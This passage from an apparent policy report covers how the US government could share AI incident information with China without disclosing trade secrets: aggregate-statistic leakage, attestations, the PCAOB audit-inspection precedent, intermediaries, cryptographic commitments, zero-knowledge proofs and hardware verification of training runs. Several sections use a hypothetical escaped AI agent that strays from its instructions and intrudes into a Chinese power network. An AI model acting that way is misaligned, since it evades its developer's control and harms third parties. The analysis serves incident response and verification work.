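Another risk is that regularly sharing a total can reveal one company's figure. Suppose the government sends Beijing the total of 100 in March. Developer A then leaves the reporting scheme, and the June total is 70. If the other companies' figures have not changed, Beijing can subtract one total from the other and learn that Developer A's figure was 30.

Both totals pass the p% rule. In June the four remaining developers have 40, 15, 10 and 5. Subtracting the two largest from their total leaves 15, well above the limit of 6. But the difference between the two totals is a single company's figure, so an official should test that difference as if it were a new total.

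According to *Technical Notes*, an agency that withheld either of two figures must also withhold the change between them. When it replaces preliminary figures with final ones, it should keep hiding the same entries, since a change in what it hides can help outsiders identify a company.

The simplest precaution for a government reporting on AI developers is to cover a fixed group of companies and stop sharing the total if one of them leaves. The government could also give the total as a range. If the March and June totals both fell between 50 and 150, for example, Beijing would see the same range both times.

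Other statistics have the same problems. If a report gives the average and the number of companies, the reader can multiply them to get the total. The median of the five figures is 15, which is one developer's exact value, although the reader may not know whose.

### Ranking the formats

The table ranks five formats by how safe they are legally and how much they would help a foreign government respond to an incident.

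| Format | Legal safety (1 = safest) | Usefulness (1 = most useful) | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary that the developer has already published | 1 | 5 | Rarely mentions incidents |
| Anonymized annual report | 2 | 3 | Arrives months late |
| Short sanitized alert | 3 | 2 | Gives little evidence that it is true |
| Total for several developers | 4 | 4 | Safety depends on what the recipient knows |
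| Redacted copy of the full report | 5 | 1 | One missed line could reveal a secret |

The short alert is the best choice for the incident channel. It keeps the details a foreign engineer would act on, and it is only two sentences long, so a lawyer can check it in a few minutes. A redacted copy could contain more clues about the intruder, but someone would have to examine every line, and the people most likely to spot a trade secret work for the company. Totals rank low because they do not help anyone respond to a break-in. They would be far more useful in negotiations over limits on computing power, but the American side would then have to decide how much to let China infer about the largest developer.

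Sometimes removing every secret would make a warning useless, for example if technicians needed to know exactly how a developer had built an escaped AI agent to respond to commands. American AI law has no clause for such cases, but TSCA requires the EPA to disclose even protected information if it decides that this is necessary to protect health or the environment from an unreasonable risk. The EPA must still preserve as much confidentiality as it can. It normally gives the company 15 business days' notice, but none if the harm is imminent.

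The short alert's lack of evidence is harder to fix, because an official makes the alert safe to share by removing many of the details Chinese officials could use to check it. The Chinese officials might want other proof, such as a formal attestation or a chance to view the file without keeping a copy.

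## Can a government confirm a fact abroad without handing over the evidence?

An American official can tell Beijing that an incident is over, or that a model crossed a threshold, without sending any of Developer A's files. If the statement reveals no protected information, the official needs neither a statute nor the company's consent to make it. But Chinese officials may not believe it. They would have more reason to if they, or someone both governments trusted, could read the files, but then an outsider would learn the secret. Cryptography could in principle prove a fact without exposing the evidence, though nobody can yet do this for the training of a frontier model.

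| Method | What the foreign government gets | Do officials disclose a secret? | Legal authority needed | Usable for AI now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | A statement, such as yes or no | Only if the answer reveals one | None, unless it does | Yes |
| View-only access | A look at the file, but no copy | Yes | A statute or the company's consent | Yes |
| Trusted intermediary | The intermediary's conclusion | Yes, to the intermediary, unless the company supplies the data itself | A statute or the company's consent | Only once both sides accept an intermediary |
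| Commitment | A sealed digital fingerprint of a file | Probably not, until they open it | None to send it; a statute or consent to open it if the file is secret | Yes |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Proof of one statement and nothing else | Only if the statement itself reveals one | None, unless it does | Not for a whole frontier training run |

### Attestations

An attestation is a government's statement that a fact is true, made without sharing the underlying evidence. After the attempted theft, CAISI could attest that the intruder took no model weights and that the company has blocked the route the intruder used, and neither fact would help a competitor.

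A yes-or-no answer reveals a secret if the question already contains it. Suppose Chinese officials asked whether Developer A trains its models on attack scenarios that a second model writes and grades. A "yes" would give them the whole method. Even if the question were based on a guess, the answer would save Chinese developers the expense of testing it.

Several answers that are harmless individually can also reveal a secret together. Suppose Beijing knows that A-5's training compute was between 1 and 10 × 10²⁶ operations. It asks whether the figure is above 5.5 × 10²⁶, then halves the remaining range with each new question. After six answers, the range would be 0.14 × 10²⁶ wide, less than 5% of the true figure of 3 × 10²⁶.

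Refusing to answer can be as informative as answering. If American officials said "no" whenever a runaway agent was not American and otherwise declined to comment, Beijing would soon read every refusal as a "yes". When American agencies respond to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) requests, they sometimes refuse to confirm or deny that a record exists, but this works only if they also give that response when there is no record. For the incident channel, the two governments could agree in advance on a short list of questions and thresholds, and on giving only one answer to each question per incident.

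Rivals have good reason to doubt each other's attestations. In 1979, anthrax killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat for more than a decade, until President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992 that the military was responsible.

If Washington admitted that an agent in a Chinese power company's network was American, Beijing would probably believe the admission, since a guilty government would rather deny it. Beijing would be much less likely to believe a claim that it was an accident.

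Washington could support a claim of containment with something Chinese engineers can observe. For example, it could announce that Developer A will shut the agent down at 14:00, and the engineers could watch the intrusion stop. That would be good evidence that the company had regained control, but it would not show that the intrusion was an accident, because an attacker can also switch off its own weapon.

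### How American inspectors got to see Chinese audit papers

The United States and China already have an arrangement for inspecting sensitive company records, but in that case the secrecy claims came mainly from the Chinese side. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the American audit regulator, inspects the accounting firms that audit companies listed on American stock exchanges. Its inspectors read the firms' working papers, which record what the auditors checked and found.

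In 2009, China's securities regulator restricted US inspectors' access to audit papers on national security grounds, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Auditing Agreement and Issues for Congress* (2022). The two countries signed a memorandum in 2013 and began a trial inspection in 2016, but the US audit regulator, the PCAOB, judged that China was not giving it enough access.

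Congress then gave the PCAOB leverage. A 2020 law required American exchanges to stop trading a company's shares if the PCAOB could not fully inspect the company's auditor for three years in a row. Congress later shortened the period to two years. About 200 Chinese companies, worth some $1.3 trillion, traded on those exchanges in 2022.

The PCAOB and the Chinese authorities signed a new agreement on August 26, 2022, but have not published it, reportedly at China's request. The PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022) lists three main terms: the PCAOB alone chooses which firms and audits to inspect, its inspectors see complete working papers and keep what they need, and they can interview everyone involved in an audit.

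The agreement has a "view only" procedure for restricted data, including information that identifies individuals. Davis Polk's *U.S. and Chinese regulators made progress on PCAOB oversight* quotes the SEC's assurance that nobody may withhold or redact anything "for any reason". Despite the procedure's name, the PCAOB can keep restricted data it needs for an inspection and can pass them to the SEC for use in enforcement, according to Winston & Strawn's *Updates on audit oversight cooperation between US PCAOB and Chinese authorities*.

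The Chinese authorities described the agreement differently. They said that documents would go through the Chinese securities regulator, as the Congressional Research Service noted, and that Chinese officials would take part in interviews. They also said that each country may carry out inspections in the other's territory (Zou 2022). The law firm Hogan Lovells explained that the Chinese regulator treated the agreement as a way for Chinese companies to give data to foreign agencies through the Chinese authorities, in line with the Data Security Law. Each government could therefore present the agreement as consistent with its own rules.

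The PCAOB tested the agreement that autumn by sending more than 30 staff to Hong Kong for nine weeks. They inspected eight audits by two firms, KPMG Huazhen and PwC Hong Kong, and deliberately included types that China had previously blocked, such as audits of large state-owned enterprises. The inspectors read thousands of unredacted pages. They also twice asked for documents to take away, and the Chinese authorities met both deadlines. In December, the PCAOB concluded that it had complete access for the first time.

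In May 2023, the PCAOB reported serious deficiencies in all four of the KPMG Huazhen audits and three of the four by PwC Hong Kong. Inspectors believed the auditors in these cases had not gathered enough evidence to support their work. PwC Hong Kong pointed out that the inspectors had not found an incorrect opinion on any company's accounts, according to the American broadcaster KEYT. The PCAOB said first inspections in other countries had produced similar results. The findings suggest that the inspectors' access was real, since anyone who had doctored the papers would probably have made them look better.

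The arrangement has lasted. George Botic, the PCAOB's acting chair, said in a September 2025 speech, *Financial Statement Auditors*, that inspections were in their fourth year and had produced critical findings at every firm. In October 2026, the PCAOB's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, watched inspectors at work in Shanghai and met senior Chinese regulators in Beijing. China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026) reported that the visit came as Washington was increasing its scrutiny of the agreement. Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026) reported that the American side said it would not lower its standards for inspections in China.

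### Whether view-only access would work for AI

The audit agreement shows that rivals can make view-only access work, but Beijing agreed to it under the threat that Chinese companies would lose access to American investors. China has no comparable leverage over an American developer that does not sell its models there. American officials would also probably reject the same terms in reverse, which would let Chinese inspectors choose which of Developer A's files to read and keep whatever they needed.

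View-only access protects some secrets much better than others. A Chinese official who read Developer A's notes could remember the training method, which fits in one sentence. Nobody could memorize a log of a runaway agent's 50,000 commands, but an engineer reading it might need only an afternoon to see whether the agent had strayed from its instructions. Chinese officials would still have to trust that the log was genuine and complete.

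Under the Trade Secrets Act, letting someone read a secret counts as disclosing it. An official therefore needs statutory authority or the company's consent to show Developer A's file to a Chinese visitor, even if the visitor takes no copy.

### Trusted intermediaries

A government can let a trusted intermediary see the data and report only a conclusion. The intermediary could be an auditor that both governments choose, or an international body like the one whose inspectors use managed access at chemical plants. Companies planning a merger do something similar when they hire a "clean team" to compare their confidential prices and report only the overall result.

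The intermediary can be a machine. Between 1996 and 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on ways to check that a sealed container held plutonium from a nuclear weapon without revealing the weapon's design. A detector measured the plutonium behind an "information barrier" and showed only a red or green light for each question, such as whether the mass was above an agreed minimum. The three parties never put the system into regular use. One difficulty was that the plutonium's owner had to be sure the machine leaked nothing, and the inspectors had to be sure nobody had rigged it to show green.

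A human auditor raises the same two worries. Most people who could understand Developer A's logs work for AI developers or might want to, and an auditor who has learned a training method would take that knowledge to any later job with a competitor. The outside auditors that American companies agreed to hire under the White House Accord would not satisfy Beijing, because the companies choose them.

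If CAISI gave Developer A's file to an intermediary, it would disclose the secret to the intermediary, even if Beijing heard only that the incident was over. Congress authorized such transfers for chemical weapons inspections but has not done so for AI. Developer A could avoid this problem by giving the intermediary access directly, since no federal official would then disclose anything. It would still have to consider export controls, under which showing controlled technology to a foreign national counts as an export even inside the United States. The intermediary's report to Beijing would raise the same legal question as an attestation.

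### Commitments

A cryptographic commitment lets a government fix the contents of a file now and reveal them later, or never. It relies on a hash function, a public formula that turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. Changing a single comma produces a completely different string. Nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same string or to reconstruct a file from its string.

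A short or predictable file needs extra protection. If the file contained only the figure "3 × 10²⁶", Chinese analysts could run every plausible figure through the formula until one matched. The sender therefore adds a long random number before calculating the fingerprint:

c = H(m, r)

Here m is the file, r is the random number, H is the hash function and c is the fingerprint. CAISI could use it as follows:

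1. On the day of an incident, CAISI calculates c from the agent's log and a random number. It sends Beijing only c.
2. Two months later, Chinese officials suspect that the Americans have rewritten the log to hide a deliberate attack.
3. CAISI shows them the log and the random number. They calculate the fingerprint themselves, and if it matches c, nobody has changed the log since the day of the incident.

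CAISI could also make a separate fingerprint for each line, and later open only the lines about the Chinese network.

A commitment does not prove that the log was accurate, since a government that planned an attack could prepare a false log beforehand. But it would have to invent the details before knowing what Chinese investigators would ask or what they would find on their own machines, so an early commitment makes a convincing lie harder.

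Sending the fingerprint is probably not a disclosure, because the recipient cannot learn anything about the file from it. No American court appears to have ruled on this. Opening the commitment discloses the file's contents, so CAISI should check that it has the authority or Developer A's consent to open it before promising Beijing that it will.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the idea in 1985. A game with two balls shows how it can work.

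Anna has a red ball and a green ball that are otherwise identical. Ben, who is colour-blind, doubts that their colours differ. He holds one in each hand, puts them behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, and shows them again. Anna says whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million.

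Ben ends up convinced that the balls differ but still does not know which is red. He learns nothing else, because he already knew each time whether he had swapped them and could have written down Anna's correct answers himself. In much the same way, cryptographers call a proof "zero knowledge" if the person checking it could have produced a realistic record of the exchange without help from the person who knows the secret.

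A cryptographic proof can confirm a fact about a number without revealing the number. Developer A could commit to its compute figure and then prove that the committed figure is below 10²⁷, and Beijing would learn nothing else. But the proof would work just as well if Developer A had committed to a false figure. To show that the figure is true, Developer A would have to prove the training calculation itself, or someone would have to check the chips.

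Proving the whole calculation is far too slow for a frontier model. A 2024 system called Kaizen took about 15 minutes to prove one training step of an image-recognition model with 10 million weights. If a new system were a thousand times faster and the work grew in proportion to the model's size, proving one step for a model with a trillion weights would still take about a day on similar hardware. Training takes many thousands of steps.

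Legally, a proof, like an attestation, discloses a secret only if the statement being proved is itself a secret. A proof that A-5's compute was below 10²⁷ would probably disclose nothing that the law protects.

### What governments can check about AI training

According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, checking a claim about AI training means confirming that the developer used its declared chips as it said and that it had no undeclared chips elsewhere. The paper proposes six largely independent ways to gather evidence for projects that use thousands of advanced chips over several months.

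Three of the six rely on people and could start soon: whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and ordinary intelligence work. How well they would work depends on how many employees know about a violation and how loyal those employees are. Interviews could also expose trade secrets, because an engineer may reveal a method while explaining what a training run was for.

Scher and Thiergart (2024) write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that physical inspections could also begin immediately. Inspectors could count a data centre's chips and install cameras to make sure that none were removed. Scher and Thiergart also suggest limiting the connections between groups of chips. For example, a group of 128 chips could have fast connections inside it but only slow ones to the outside. The group could still run a model that answers users' questions, but it could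 not contribute efficiently to a large training run. This limit would need only minor changes to existing technology and would not expose any code.

The other three methods in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* use hardware and need much more work:

- **Network taps.** A device that both sides have inspected would copy data passing between chips. A small computing cluster that both sides trust would analyse the copies and report whether they matched the training run that the developer had declared.
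- **Sensors.** Power meters and similar instruments would estimate how much work the chips had done, so that a developer could not hide a second training run. The trusted cluster would also repeat parts of the declared run to check it.
- **Security features in the chips.** The chips would keep reliable records of their own activity for confidential analysis. Some of the necessary features are already common, but a state could probably still tamper with them.

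The researchers expect that states could get around all three until engineers make substantial progress. For instance, nobody has yet built the trusted clusters, and sensors need better methods for detecting code written to fool them.

A related tool might help with incidents sooner. Some AI chips can run a program in a sealed area that keeps the data hidden from everyone, including the program's author. Chinese investigators could write a program that searches an agent's log for orders to attack China's power grid. American engineers would check that the program could output only "yes" or "no" before the chip ran it. If CAISI had sent Beijing a fingerprint of the log on the day of the incident, the program could also confirm that it was searching that log. But Scher and Thiergart warn that existing chips may not be secure enough against a well-resourced state.

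The equipment's location affects how export law applies. American export rules do not count some encrypted transfers of technology as exports, but this exemption does not cover data that someone deliberately stores in China. Sending controlled technology to a trusted cluster in Shanghai could therefore require an export licence. If the equipment stayed in Developer A's own data centre and sent out only a "yes" or "no", officials would have no secret to disclose. However, they would need the company's cooperation, because CAISI has no power to make a developer install anything.
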